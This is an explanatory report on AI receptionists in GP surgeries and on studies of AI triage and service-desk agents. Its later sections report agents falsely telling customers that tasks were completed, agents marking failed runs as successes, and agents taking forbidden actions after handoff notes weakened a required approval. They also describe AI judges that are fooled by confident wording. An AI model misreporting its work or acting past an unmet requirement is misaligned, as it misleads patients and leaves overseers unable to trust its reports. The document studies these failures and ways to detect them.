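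The company and the patients may both be describing Emma correctly. Each surgery controls Emma's language settings, and at one surgery that Healthwatch Doncaster spoke to, nobody knew whether anyone had ever used them. Each surgery also sets how many times a caller must ask for a person, so "at any time" can be true of the software even when a caller at a particular surgery has to ask three times, in English, with a voice the software struggles to recognize.

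Gordon House surgery in west London was taking 350 to 400 calls a day and had lost five of its last six reception recruits. Cellan-Jones reports in *Dear AI EMMA -You're fired!* that Emma, the AI agent on its phone line, answered immediately and ended the 8 a.m. rush. But it recorded a patient called Peter as "Pizza", and it didn't ask callers who needed medication which one, so staff had to ring them back. Patients learned to get transferred by repeating that they didn't want to speak to it. When many did this, the phone queues returned, people began turning up in person, and the practice gave notice on the contract.

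At Gordon House, a receptionist read each garbled message and could see that something was wrong. A shift of patients to the front desk is harder to find in phone data. Several surgeries told Healthwatch Doncaster that their phones had gone quiet while the front desk got busier, which would have looked like an improvement to anyone who checked only the phones. At one South Yorkshire surgery, patients who could not use Emma started arriving before the doors opened at eight. They took same-day appointments while other patients were still answering the agent's questions on the phone. Callers accused them of jumping the queue, and receptionists faced more aggression. The surgery then stopped offering same-day bookings in person, the one route that had worked for people who couldn't manage the phone. It later turned Emma off.

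Other surgeries have done better. A Barnsley practice had used the system for longer than any other Healthwatch found. Its manager at first wanted to stop, but after six months she said she would do it again. Many patients, especially younger ones, prefer the system to queuing on the phone. The practices that succeeded had someone who read the agent's output, reported mistakes and checked that the supplier had fixed them. Healthwatch thinks this is a full-time job.

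A simpler remedy is to keep a list of patients' phone numbers and always put calls from them straight through to a person. Practice managers told Healthwatch that this was among their most valuable features. But hardly any patients know the list exists, and some surgeries accept requests to join it only by email or online form, which excludes many of the people it is for.

### What NHS England asks of practices

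NHS England's *Virtual (AI) Receptionist Solutions*, also covered by the GP magazine Pulse (2026), lets each practice decide whether to use an AI receptionist. It advises practices to first carry out a clinical safety assessment, plan for system failures, and keep other routes open for patients who may struggle with automation, including disabled people and those with language barriers or little confidence with technology. It also says the agent should add to existing ways of reaching the practice, not replace them.

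Practices have to supply eight national measures of their phone service, normally through their telephone company. NHS England warns that if an AI receptionist from another company answers the calls, both the practice and its telephone company "may lose sight of the overall call volumes". It therefore advises practices to ask the AI supplier how it will provide the data. Without a reliable count of incoming calls, a practice cannot work out how many requests went missing.

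The advice gives 99.9% uptime during a surgery's core hours as an example of a service standard, which would allow about three minutes of failure a week. A system that answers every call but misunderstands a tenth of them can still meet this target. The advice does not include testing the agent with local accents or counting callers who gave up, although Healthwatch Doncaster's guide for surgeries does include that count.

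Contract rules add some pressure to answer every request. NHS England (2026) is changing the GP contract for 2026/27 to clarify that practices should not ask patients to call back, and to stop online consultation systems from capping the number of requests. The SSA's busy messages would conflict with the first rule if it applied to them. An AI receptionist makes compliance easier because it can answer every caller at once, but callers who hang up on it are no better off than those told to call back the next day.

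### Why complaints do not fill the gap

Callers who give up rarely complain, and complaining may be hardest for those the agent serves worst. For example, a patient with impaired speech may have to call the same number to complain.

Complaints can still reveal kinds of failure that the phone figures have no category for. A document from the South West Clinical Senate (2026), an NHS advisory body, mentions reports from Hertfordshire of AI receptionists on WhatsApp "losing or closing requests". It also quotes a patient who went to an appointment booked through an automated system and found the surgery had no trace of it. That could be a false success, but a member of staff might also have deleted the booking, and only the system's records could show which happened.

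Watchdogs can seek out people who would not contact them. Healthwatch Rotherham visits drop-in sessions for migrants and for people with hearing loss, and it has told older people and veterans that they can opt out of the AI receptionist, Emma. Its manager, Kym Gleeson, has also said that Emma sped up call handling overall, according to Tech Times UK.

In July 2026, 95 people contacted the watchdog Healthwatch Rotherham about subjects ranging from cancelled operations to bereavement support. Its *You said, we did July 2026* (2026) quotes one complaint about an AI receptionist, from someone whose elderly mother did not know how to use it. These contacts are too few and too varied to give a failure rate, and it is unclear how many surgeries in South Yorkshire use such systems or how many calls the systems answer.

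## Tests of AI triage on patient messages and written cases

Phone statistics can't show how many of the requests that an AI agent closed needed a human, because nobody has checked what should have happened to each one. Researchers can test this by having doctors label a set of messages and then giving the same messages to AI tools. These tests measure only whether the tools recognize messages that need a human.

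### Two thousand text messages from Medicaid patients

Most tests use made-up cases, but *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 2,000 real messages. Patients in Virginia, Washington and Ohio had texted them to a care network between January 2023 and November 2025. The patients were on Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes. The researchers dropped messages that were only about scheduling, bills or refills, so the rest mentioned a symptom, a complaint or a need for help with care. Three physicians labelled each message without seeing one another's labels or any AI output, and a senior physician settled any remaining disagreements. The physicians marked 165 messages (8.25%) as hazards, such as escalating drug use, a problem in pregnancy or a child's overdose.

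Basu and colleagues tested thirteen setups. Some were simple, such as keyword rules or *logistic regression*, a statistical method that adds up weights for the words in a message. Others were parts of a decision-support system the network had deployed. The researchers also tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which they instructed to put patient safety first and lean toward escalation. The table gives six of the results, and its last column is calculated from the published counts.

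| Tool | Hazards caught, of 165 | Sensitivity | Specificity | Hazard rate among unflagged messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 160 | 97.0% | 9.3% | 2.9% |
| Deployed system's action recommender | 70 | 42.4% | 80.2% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 53 | 32.1% | 86.3% | 6.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 29.7% | 87.1% | 6.8% |
| Keyword rules | 10 | 6.1% | 98.3% | 7.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 1.8% | 99.5% | 8.2% |

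Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled 91.4% of the 2,000 messages correctly but caught only three of the hazards. A message it left unflagged was almost as likely to be a hazard as one picked at random. Logistic regression caught nearly all the hazards, but only by flagging 1,825 messages.

One version of the deployed system caught 4 of the 165 hazards, although its developers had tuned it for high sensitivity on other messages from the same network. Another version caught 154 but flagged 1,828 messages. Basu and colleagues attribute the poor calibration to differences between the messages used for tuning and those in the test. An operator therefore can't assume that a threshold will keep working once it is set.

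Before the test, the researchers set a target of at least 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity for working without a clinician. They based it on the trial of an AI system that diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a doctor. No setup reached the target, and neither did any of 217 ways of pooling the tools' results or any of 156 pairings in which both tools had to flag a message. The best balanced combination had a sensitivity of 68.5% and a specificity of 57.5%.

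Human staff might fail this target too. The Dutch triage nurses who missed 32% of life-threatening conditions had a specificity of about 50%, even though they could ask callers questions. But their task was different, and the study of the 2,000 messages did not test the assistants who would normally sort them, so it can't show whether the AI tools are worse than the people they might replace.

### How dangerous the unflagged messages were

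Two setups met an easier target of at least 80% sensitivity, with a clinician reading everything the tools flagged. One was a high-recall screen using logistic regression with an adjusted threshold. The other was a review workflow that sent a message to a clinician if at least two of the thirteen tools flagged it.

| Per 1,000 messages | High-recall screen | Review workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for a clinician | 729 | 878 |
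| Left unflagged | 271 | 122 |
| Hazards among the unflagged | 12 | 5 |
| Hazard rate among the unflagged | 4.4% | 4.1% |
| Hazards expected in a random selection of that size | 22 | 10 |

With the high-recall screen, about one in 23 of the messages that no clinician read would be a hazard, roughly half the overall rate of 8.25%. If the clinic instead left 271 randomly chosen messages unread, it would miss about 22 hazards, so the screen misses about 10 fewer per 1,000 messages. The review workflow misses fewer hazards than the screen mainly because clinicians read more of the messages, and those left unread are about as likely to be hazards under either method.

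Leaving the 271 messages unread saves a clinician 259 needless reads but misses 12 hazards. That is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 22 times as bad as a needless read. If reading a text takes half a minute, 22 needless reads take 11 minutes. Some of the hazards may have been mild enough to justify missing them to save that much time, but a child's overdose clearly isn't. The developers of the network's own software had trained part of it to treat a miss as 25 times as bad as a false alarm. At that ratio, having clinicians read every message would be slightly better than using either setup.

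The miss rate of 12 per 1,000 is also uncertain. It is based on 24 missed hazards in the test, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 18 per 1,000. The screen may also do worse on new messages, because Basu and colleagues picked it as the most specific of 2,242 settings that reached 85% sensitivity on the test messages.

The tools look more useful for deciding what to read first. Of the 120 messages that seven or more tools flagged, 30 were hazards. A nurse who started with those 120 would reach some of the worst cases sooner and could still read the rest later in the day.

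Several of the researchers work for Waymark, the company whose network supplied the messages, and the network also paid the physicians who labelled them. The findings are unfavourable to the company's software, which makes a bias towards it less likely. But the network employs clinicians, so it may benefit from the conclusion that AI tools need clinicians working alongside them. The language models were also at a disadvantage because the other trained tools had learned from labelled messages from the network. The patients were unusual too, averaging about four emergency visits a year, roughly four times the national figure for adults on Medicaid.

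### ChatGPT Health and the emergencies it missed

A tool can also describe a danger correctly and still recommend waiting. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, found this in OpenAI's consumer health service two days after its launch in January. ChatGPT Health was not connected to a clinic, so it could get a request to a human only by persuading the user to seek care.

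The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios, each with and without measurements such as blood results. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether there was an obstacle to getting care, and whether the message included a misleading remark, such as a friend's opinion that it was nothing serious. That gave 16 variants of each of the 60 cases, or 960 responses. For each variant, ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department.

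ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies (33 of 64 responses). The emergencies were all either a severe asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. One response described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", then noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

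In a supplementary test of stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Pooling these responses with those from the main test would lower the rate of under-triage from 52% to 17%. Neither rate is an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health missed emergencies in everyday use, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers chose. The difference between the two tests suggests that it recognized textbook cases but had trouble when the danger lay in how an illness was developing.

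Misleading remarks had the largest effect in borderline cases, where the advice changed in 13.3% of responses with them and 3.3% without them. Slightly more than half of the changes were toward less urgent care. Nurses on the Copenhagen hotline had similarly faced callers who played down their symptoms. ChatGPT Health also advised 65% of people who could have stayed at home to seek care they did not need, usually a doctor's appointment. It sent none of them to the emergency department.

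Its suicide safeguard, a banner with a crisis line's number, was supposed to appear when a user was at risk, but it did so inconsistently. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only his symptoms and history, but in none when the researchers added normal blood results. A rule that talk of suicide must always reach a human helps little if irrelevant details can keep it from being applied.

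### How much of the error came from the test

OpenAI objected to the method. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The prompt did restrict ChatGPT Health in ways that ordinary users don't, requiring it to pick one of four letters, rely only on the message and ask no questions before answering.

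Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much these restrictions mattered. They gave the same 60 cases to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the variations in race, sex and so on. Overall accuracy barely differed from ChatGPT Health's on the same versions, at 81.8% against 80.0%. On the four emergency cases, however, the rate of under-triage depended heavily on the format:

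| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with the original instructions | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |

Two language models had converted the free-text answers into letters. Every answer they marked as a miss got the letter for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, although these answers typically advised being seen the same day. In the ketoacidosis case without measurements, the models being tested told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones at once, and to go to the emergency department if the levels were high or they couldn't check. A physician who reviewed a sample thought this was safe, and doubted that the asthma patient without measurements needed to go to the emergency department.

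This partly supports OpenAI's complaint, but models don't reliably score better with free text. Fraile Navarro and colleagues argued in an earlier version of their paper that natural conversation restores performance, but withdrew that claim after the larger test suggested the opposite. They also tested the underlying models, not ChatGPT Health itself. In every format, models scored poorly on the asthma case without measurements.

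An agent that answers a clinic's phone faces something like the forced choice, because it has to either create an urgent task or not. It can reasonably tell a caller who has a ketone meter to go to hospital if the reading is high. But if it then files the request as routine, nobody at the clinic will find out what the meter showed.

### Results for newer models

ChatGPT has changed since January. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians judged GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May, to have missed warning signs or a needed referral less often than older models or physicians who wrote their own answers. OpenAI gives no rate of missed emergencies. In July, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's health features to more US users and gave paying customers a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) also reports that more than 70% of early users'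 health conversations took place outside the dedicated health section, the part Ramaswamy and colleagues tested.

Outside researchers have since tested several newer models. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 cases in Chinese and gave each case to six models three times, for 900 responses. The models could answer in their own words, and two urologists sorted the answers into emergency care, an ordinary appointment or staying at home. GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.8-MAX and the health assistant Ant Afu caught every emergency in every run. Kimi 3.0 caught 98.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 caught 93.3%. No model sent more than 4% of the other cases to the emergency department.

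Overall accuracy was 89%, and most errors involved choosing between an appointment and staying at home. Half of the 50 cases were emergencies, so a model that sent everyone to hospital would have scored 50%. One of the cases Claude missed was a 58-year-old man with diabetes, a slight fever, and numbness and swelling between the legs. These can be early signs of Fournier gangrene, an infection that destroys tissue and needs surgery within a day. Claude attributed the numbness partly to diabetic nerve damage and suggested a routine visit "today or tomorrow".

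Claude missed three of the 25 emergencies at least once, but it caught them in four of the nine runs. A patient who sent the same message again would therefore sometimes have got the right advice, and an operator who tests a message once can't be sure how the agent will handle it next time.

An answer could get the urgency right and still include unsafe advice. Kimi and DeepSeek correctly told a man with a trapped, swollen foreskin to go to the emergency department, but also gave him detailed instructions for forcing it back himself, which the urologists judged unsafe. The urologists found dangerous errors in 3.1% of all responses.

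Results vary more in other specialties. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that, on respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%, based on 50 responses per model. *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage* reports that ChatGPT, Google Gemini and the medical search tool OpenEvidence all identified every case in the most urgent category, with overall accuracy between 70% and 80%.

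The fifteen chatbots in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) made 23 under-triage errors on emergencies. They reported high confidence in all 23, as they did in nearly 96% of their answers. A rule that forwarded a request whenever the chatbot was unsure would have caught none of these errors.

### Why real messages are harder

If GPT-5.6 Sol did as well on the Medicaid messages as on the urology cases, it would flag about 119 of every 1,000 messages and miss no hazards. The high-recall screen flagged 729 and missed 12. The two tests used different models and kinds of case, but Basu and colleagues saw a similar gap when they gave the same models 41 cases written by physicians. They also showed each model eight labelled messages from the network before it answered. The table shows the share of hazards caught.

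| Model | Written cases | Real messages | Written cases, with examples | Real messages, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.5% | 29.7% | 100% | 21.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.2% | 32.1% | 100% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% | 1.8% | 74.1% | 2.4% |

The examples made two of the three models worse on the real messages. A developer who tested only on the written cases would have concluded that the examples had solved the problem for both.

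Part of the explanation is probably that whoever writes a case already knows the diagnosis and includes the facts that point to it. Real messages were shorter than written cases, averaging 28 words compared with 39, and more of them contained colloquial language (59% compared with 20%). Basu and colleagues also blame abbreviations and unstated context, but they counted both more often in the written cases. The selection of cases may also matter, because two-thirds of the written cases were hazards, and physicians who set out to write a hazard are likely to choose a clear one.

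The three physicians' initial labels for the real messages matched closely, so the messages contained enough information for people to agree. However, the physicians worked for the same network and may have shared a view of what counts as a hazard that nobody had explained to the models. The labelled examples should have conveyed some of that view, but they didn't help. This counts against the explanation, although eight examples may be too few.

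Patients also leave out important details. In an Oxford University trial, 1,298 British adults received written medical scenarios, and some of them discussed theirs with a chatbot. Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, reports that the chatbots identified 95% of the conditions when researchers typed in the full scenario, but only 34% when participants described it themselves. Participants who used a chatbot did no better than those who used their usual sources, mostly search engines. Riddle (2026), in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, describes one participant who wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had" and was told to go to the emergency room. Another, assigned the same life-threatening condition, left out that phrase, and the chatbot suggested aspirin and staying home. OpenAI told Riddle that the trial had used an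 older version of ChatGPT and that it had since addressed some of the concerns. But even a better model can't take account of a symptom that the patient leaves out, unless it prompts the patient for more detail.

AI triage also tends to be more accurate when a case includes measurements, which patients texting from home often don't have. In the free-text answers that Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected, accuracy was 84.7% on cases with measurements and 72.6% on cases without them.

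### After the first message

In nearly all these tests, the model received one message and gave one answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues estimate that 37% of the free-text answers in their test asked the patient a question and 60% made urgent care depend on something the model didn't know, but nobody replied to the model. They recommend writing the patient's replies in advance, so that a model can ask questions before researchers score its decision. *CARE-Bench* (2026) proposes revealing a patient's story in stages to see whether the advice changes as it should. Basu and colleagues could not do this with the Medicaid messages because their data did not link messages from the same conversation.

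The tests also count a hazard as caught once the tool flags it, even if nobody responds. The high-recall screen caught 70.5 hazards per 1,000 messages. At the success rates assumed earlier for sending, delivery and action, about 66 of those would get a response, so about four more would be lost.

The clinician might also overlook some of the flagged messages, fewer than one in ten of which were hazards. Basu and colleagues did not measure how long clinicians would take to read 729 messages or how many hazards they would recognize. If clinicians overlooked 7% of the flagged hazards, sensitivity would fall from 85.5% to 79.5%, just below the easier target.

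When a tool can only advise, the outcome depends on what the patient does. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates between 2% and 17.2%, and no study that reported a serious adverse event attributable to AI triage. But in one of the studies, 53% of the patients the tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may have recovered or seen a doctor elsewhere, but a clinic that the tool did not alert would have no reason to call those who had not.

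## Simulated tests of whether agents hand over, ask or falsely report success

The tests on patient messages stop once a tool has rated the message. An agent in real use then has to act on it, for example by booking an appointment or creating a task for a nurse, and it can fail to do so while telling the caller that everything is arranged. Researchers study this failure with simulated service desks, in which an agent talks to a fictional customer and works in mock software. Because they control the software, they can compare what the agent told the customer with the software's records.

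### How a simulated service desk works

*τ-bench* (2024) set the pattern for many later tests. A language model plays a customer, following instructions that the agent can't see, such as to cancel a flight and ask for a refund. The agent receives a written company policy and tools for looking up and changing bookings or orders, and for transferring the customer to a human. After the conversation, a program checks whether the final database matches the one that the correct actions would have produced, and whether the agent gave the customer any information the task required. The agent must pass both checks.

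*τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025), usually written tau2-bench, added a telecom desk where the customer also has tools. Only the agent can change anything on the airline and retail desks, but on the telecom desk the agent may have to talk the customer through fixing a phone, and the customer can see whether the fix worked. The airline and retail desks in this newer test still use the two-part score, according to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026).

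The great strength of this score is that an agent can't pass by falsely claiming success. If it says it has issued a refund but the database contains no refund, it fails.

### What the score misses about transfers

Handing a customer to a person does not change a booking, so when a transfer is the correct response, the final database should match the initial one. It would also match if the agent did nothing.

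| Correct handling | What the agent does | Does the database reveal the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Change the booking | Says it changed the booking but did not | Yes |
| Change the booking | Transfers the customer needlessly | Yes |
| Transfer the customer | Changes the booking against policy | Yes |
| Transfer the customer | Refuses, or does nothing | No |
| Transfer the customer | Transfers without explaining the problem | No |

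The agent could still fail in the last two cases if the task required it to tell the customer something specific.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that quit immediately passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks on the original τ-bench. In one type of airline task, the agent is supposed to look up a ticket, find that it is non-refundable and deny the refund. An agent that ignores the customer leaves the database in the same state, so it passes too.

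The simulation also has no person to receive a transfer, so it can't test whether a request reaches someone or what they do with it.

### False success at three service desks

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined how agents ended the conversations they failed. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, failed 1,730 of 9,876 published tau2-bench conversations. In 616 of these failures, the agent's last message claimed that it had completed something. In 753, the agent admitted that it couldn't finish, asked whether to proceed or said that it was handing over to a human. The other 361 were ambiguous.

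| Desk | Conversations | Failures | False successes, share of failures | False successes, share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 6% |

The last column is calculated from the others. About one in ten airline or retail conversations ended with a false assurance. Researchers wrote these tasks to test agents, so the rate on ordinary calls may be quite different.

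False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. Qwen3-Max-Thinking reasons at length before it answers. In the cases Advani inspected, this reasoning consisted mostly of arguments that the action should have worked, with no check of whether it had.

The telecom figure may be low because the customer could check the result, and an agent can't easily claim that a phone is fixed when the customer can see that it isn't. Advani presents this only as a hypothesis, because there was a single telecom desk with 15 false successes, and its tasks differed from the others in other ways too. If this explanation is right, medical practices have a problem, since patients usually can't see whether a message has reached the doctor. A text message sent when a nurse opens the request would give patients something to check.

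### What the labels count as false success

A program assigned the labels by searching each agent's last message for phrases such as "has been processed" or "I cannot". Human labels agreed with the program's in 91.5% of a sample of 200. The labels don't quite match the definition of false success used here, which requires that the claimed action never happened. They show only that the agent claimed to have done something and that the final database was wrong, so an agent that cancelled the right flight but refunded the wrong amount could get the same label.

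A more serious gap is that the program treated "transferring you to a human agent" as an honest failure without checking whether the agent had used the transfer tool. An agent that announced a transfer but never made it would count as honest, even though this is the false success that a medical practice most needs to know about. The 616 therefore probably include some cases where the agent really did act but took the wrong action, and may leave out some where it announced a transfer but never made it.

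Advani also studied AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday tasks involving apps such as email, payments and music. There the agent records "success" or "fail" in a database field, so the labels don't depend on a search for phrases. Among 1,879 failed runs with such a record, agents marked 1,425 (75.8%) as successes. This isn't a general rate, because the models were older and the figure leaves out runs with no status and two agent designs that always reported success. But it does show that false success isn't merely a product of the program's phrase search.

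### Why AI judges missed false successes

An operator might try to catch these cases by having a second language model read each transcript. Advani tested five such judges and used *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well they separated false successes from genuine ones. AUROC is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. The measure doesn't depend on how common false successes are or on how suspicious a transcript has to look before the operator investigates it.

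The best result from any judge was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it did not see the agent's last message, and many results were close to 0.5. Asking the judges to work through a checklist made little difference. Giving three of them the full task description, including the actions the agent should have taken, did not help much either.

The judges gave too much weight to confident wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated the likelihood of failure 0.27 to 0.36 lower when the agent ended the conversation by claiming to have completed the task than when it admitted that it couldn't finish. They did this whether or not the agent had completed the task. An operator who used these judges to choose between two agents might well pick the one that hides its failures.

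A much simpler program did better, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it was not trained on. It counts the words and word pairs in a conversation and learns which tend to accompany false successes.

This result is partly circular, because the program looks for words and the labels also came from words. When Advani removed the 30 most useful words and phrases, the score hardly changed. Training on everything except the last message gave 0.92, so the signal isn't only in the text that determined the labels. But scores that high occurred only when the same tasks appeared in both training and testing, which lets a program learn which tasks agents tend to fail. The AppWorld results are more reassuring, because a similar program given only the sequence of the agent's actions reached 0.95 at telling false successes from admitted failures, while the best judge got 0.54.

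If 70 of 1,000 conversations are false successes and reviewers read the 100 that the word-counting program ranks as most suspicious, they will find about 50 of the 70, and the other 50 conversations they read will be fine. Advani reports that the best judge finds only 13% of false successes when it flags the same share of conversations, compared with the program's 72%. This comparison is unfair to the judge, because the published figures imply that false successes made up about 45% of its test conversations but only about 7% of the program's. When 45% of conversations are false successes, flagging a tenth of all conversations can't catch more than about 22% of the false successes. The program also has a higher AUROC, a measure that this difference doesn't affect.

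The program also works less well on kinds of conversation it wasn't trained on. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and used it on retail ones, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.69, and it took 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind to get back to around 0.8. So a dental practice couldn't simply install a program trained on flight changes. The judges were models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are now well behind the best, so newer ones may do better. For an action as important as a message to a doctor, checking the records for the message is more reliable than either method, and transcript checks should be only one part of monitoring.

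### Whether agents ask when information is missing

Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), who work at the data company Scale AI, tested whether agents that lack a crucial fact ask for it or guess. In *HIL-BENCH*, they left three to five such facts out of each of 300 software and database tasks. For example, one task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in motor races without defining "quick". The agent can ask a simulated human questions. The simulated human supplies the missing fact if the question is about one of the gaps and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

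The table shows the share of tasks each model solved at least once in three attempts and the share of gaps it asked about.

| Model | Database tasks, told everything | Database tasks, had to ask | Gaps found | Software tasks, told everything | Software tasks, had to ask | Gaps found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 62% | 69% | 12% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 60% | 88% | 7% | 38% |
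| GPT-5.4-Pro | 86% | 17% | 23% | 64% | 2% | 31% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 15% | 72% | 3% | 26% |

The models could do most of the work when they had the facts, but they often went ahead without them. Success rates fell so sharply partly because an agent has to find every missing fact to solve a task. An agent that finds each one 62% of the time will find all four in a task only about 15% of the time (0.62⁴). It would be more likely to succeed on a phone call with only one missing fact.

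Most of the gaps became visible only after the agent had started working. Claude Opus 4.6 found 63% of the gaps in a database task when it could explore the database, but 11% when it could only read the task description. Similarly, an agent at a doctor's surgery could discover only while booking that two patients share a name and date of birth. If it had to ask all its questions at the start of the call, it would not be able to ask about this.

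Elfeki and colleagues also score how well the agent asks. *Precision* is the share of its questions that concern a real gap, and *recall* is the share of gaps it asks about. Their main score, Ask-F1, is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that asks 50 questions to find four out of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. This stops an agent from scoring well by asking about everything. But the formula gives a needless question about the same weight as a missed gap, which is wrong when a miss is 200 times as bad. A clinic could reasonably prefer an agent with a lower Ask-F1 and a higher recall.

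The results suggest that developers can train agents to ask. When Elfeki and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for good questions, its questions and success rate both improved, including on the kind of task it had not trained on. It is much less clear whether this would carry over to frightened or impatient callers, because the simulated human always knew the answer and never tired of being asked.

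### How a firm requirement weakens between agents

In some systems, one agent takes the call and another acts on its handoff note. The note can mention a requirement without making clear that it is binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent seeking to send a summary to an outside company. A reviewing agent correctly notes that a security approval is missing. The handoff note mentions the approval but describes it as a formality that can follow later, and the next agent asks to send the summary.

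The simulations covered 1,296 such cases with six model configurations. In every case, the first agent had spotted the obstacle. The last agent saw the note but not the full policy.

| How the note treated the requirement | Requirement weakened or lost | Last agent chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Copied in full | 0% | 0% |
| Summarized in a form designed to preserve it | 27.8% | 0% |
| Fitted into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
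| Left for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Summarized several times in a row | 97.2% | 31.9% |

Sun and colleagues then repaired 64 notes, most of them damaged, by restoring four facts: that the action must stop, what is missing, who can resolve it and what to do in the meantime. The last agent then recognized the obstacle in 99.2% of runs, up from 6.2%, and forbidden actions fell from 85.2% of runs to none. Telling the last agent to check for authorization worked nearly as well, with forbidden actions in 1.6% of runs, but did not repair the notes. A test that checks only the final action would miss the damaged notes, which could still mislead the next reader.

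These rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers built pressures such as deadlines into many of the cases and told the last agent not to stop unless it met an explicit obstacle. Models also differed widely. Across all conditions combined, GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning turned on did so in 58.3% of cases.

In a clinic, "A nurse must ring today, because she takes blood thinners and hit her head" could plausibly become "patient had a fall and would like a call". The second version is true, but it omits the deadline, the blood thinners and the head injury, so an agent sorting requests into queues would have little reason to treat it as urgent. Recording the deadline and the person responsible in separate fields would make such omissions less likely than a free-text summary would.

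### Tools that return wrong results without an error

An agent can also mislead a caller when its software wrongly indicates that a request went through. For instance, an agent placing the orders that went to the unknown queue at the US Department of Veterans Affairs would have seen no error to report.

In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent slightly incorrect requests to 15 public research databases. Eleven accepted at least one without returning an error, for instance by ignoring a misspelled filter and counting far too many records. One count was 691 times too large.

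They then built a catalog of 400 records and asked agents how many matched two or three conditions. With faults of this kind in place, seven open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) gave the wrong count in 74.0% of runs.

A simple check can expose many of these faults. The number of patients over 65 with diabetes plus the number over 65 without it must equal the total number over 65. If the database ignores the diabetes condition, it might return 120 for all three counts, so the first two would add up to 240 instead of 120. Dip and colleagues gave the results of such checks to a second model, which correctly flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs. But when the agents received the flag as advice, they still passed on the suspect number in 77.4% of the flagged runs.

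The table shows the share of runs with a wrong answer when the database was faulty.

| What happened after a failed check | Seven open models | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% |
| The agent got a warning | 70.1% | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% |
| It got a warning and could answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% |
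| The software withheld the number | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

Permission to abstain greatly reduced the open models' wrong answers, but only when combined with a warning. With both, between 0% and 59% of answers were still wrong, depending on the model. A general instruction to be cautious and abstain where necessary left 73.3% wrong. Withholding the number worked for all of these models because it didn't rely on the agent's decision.

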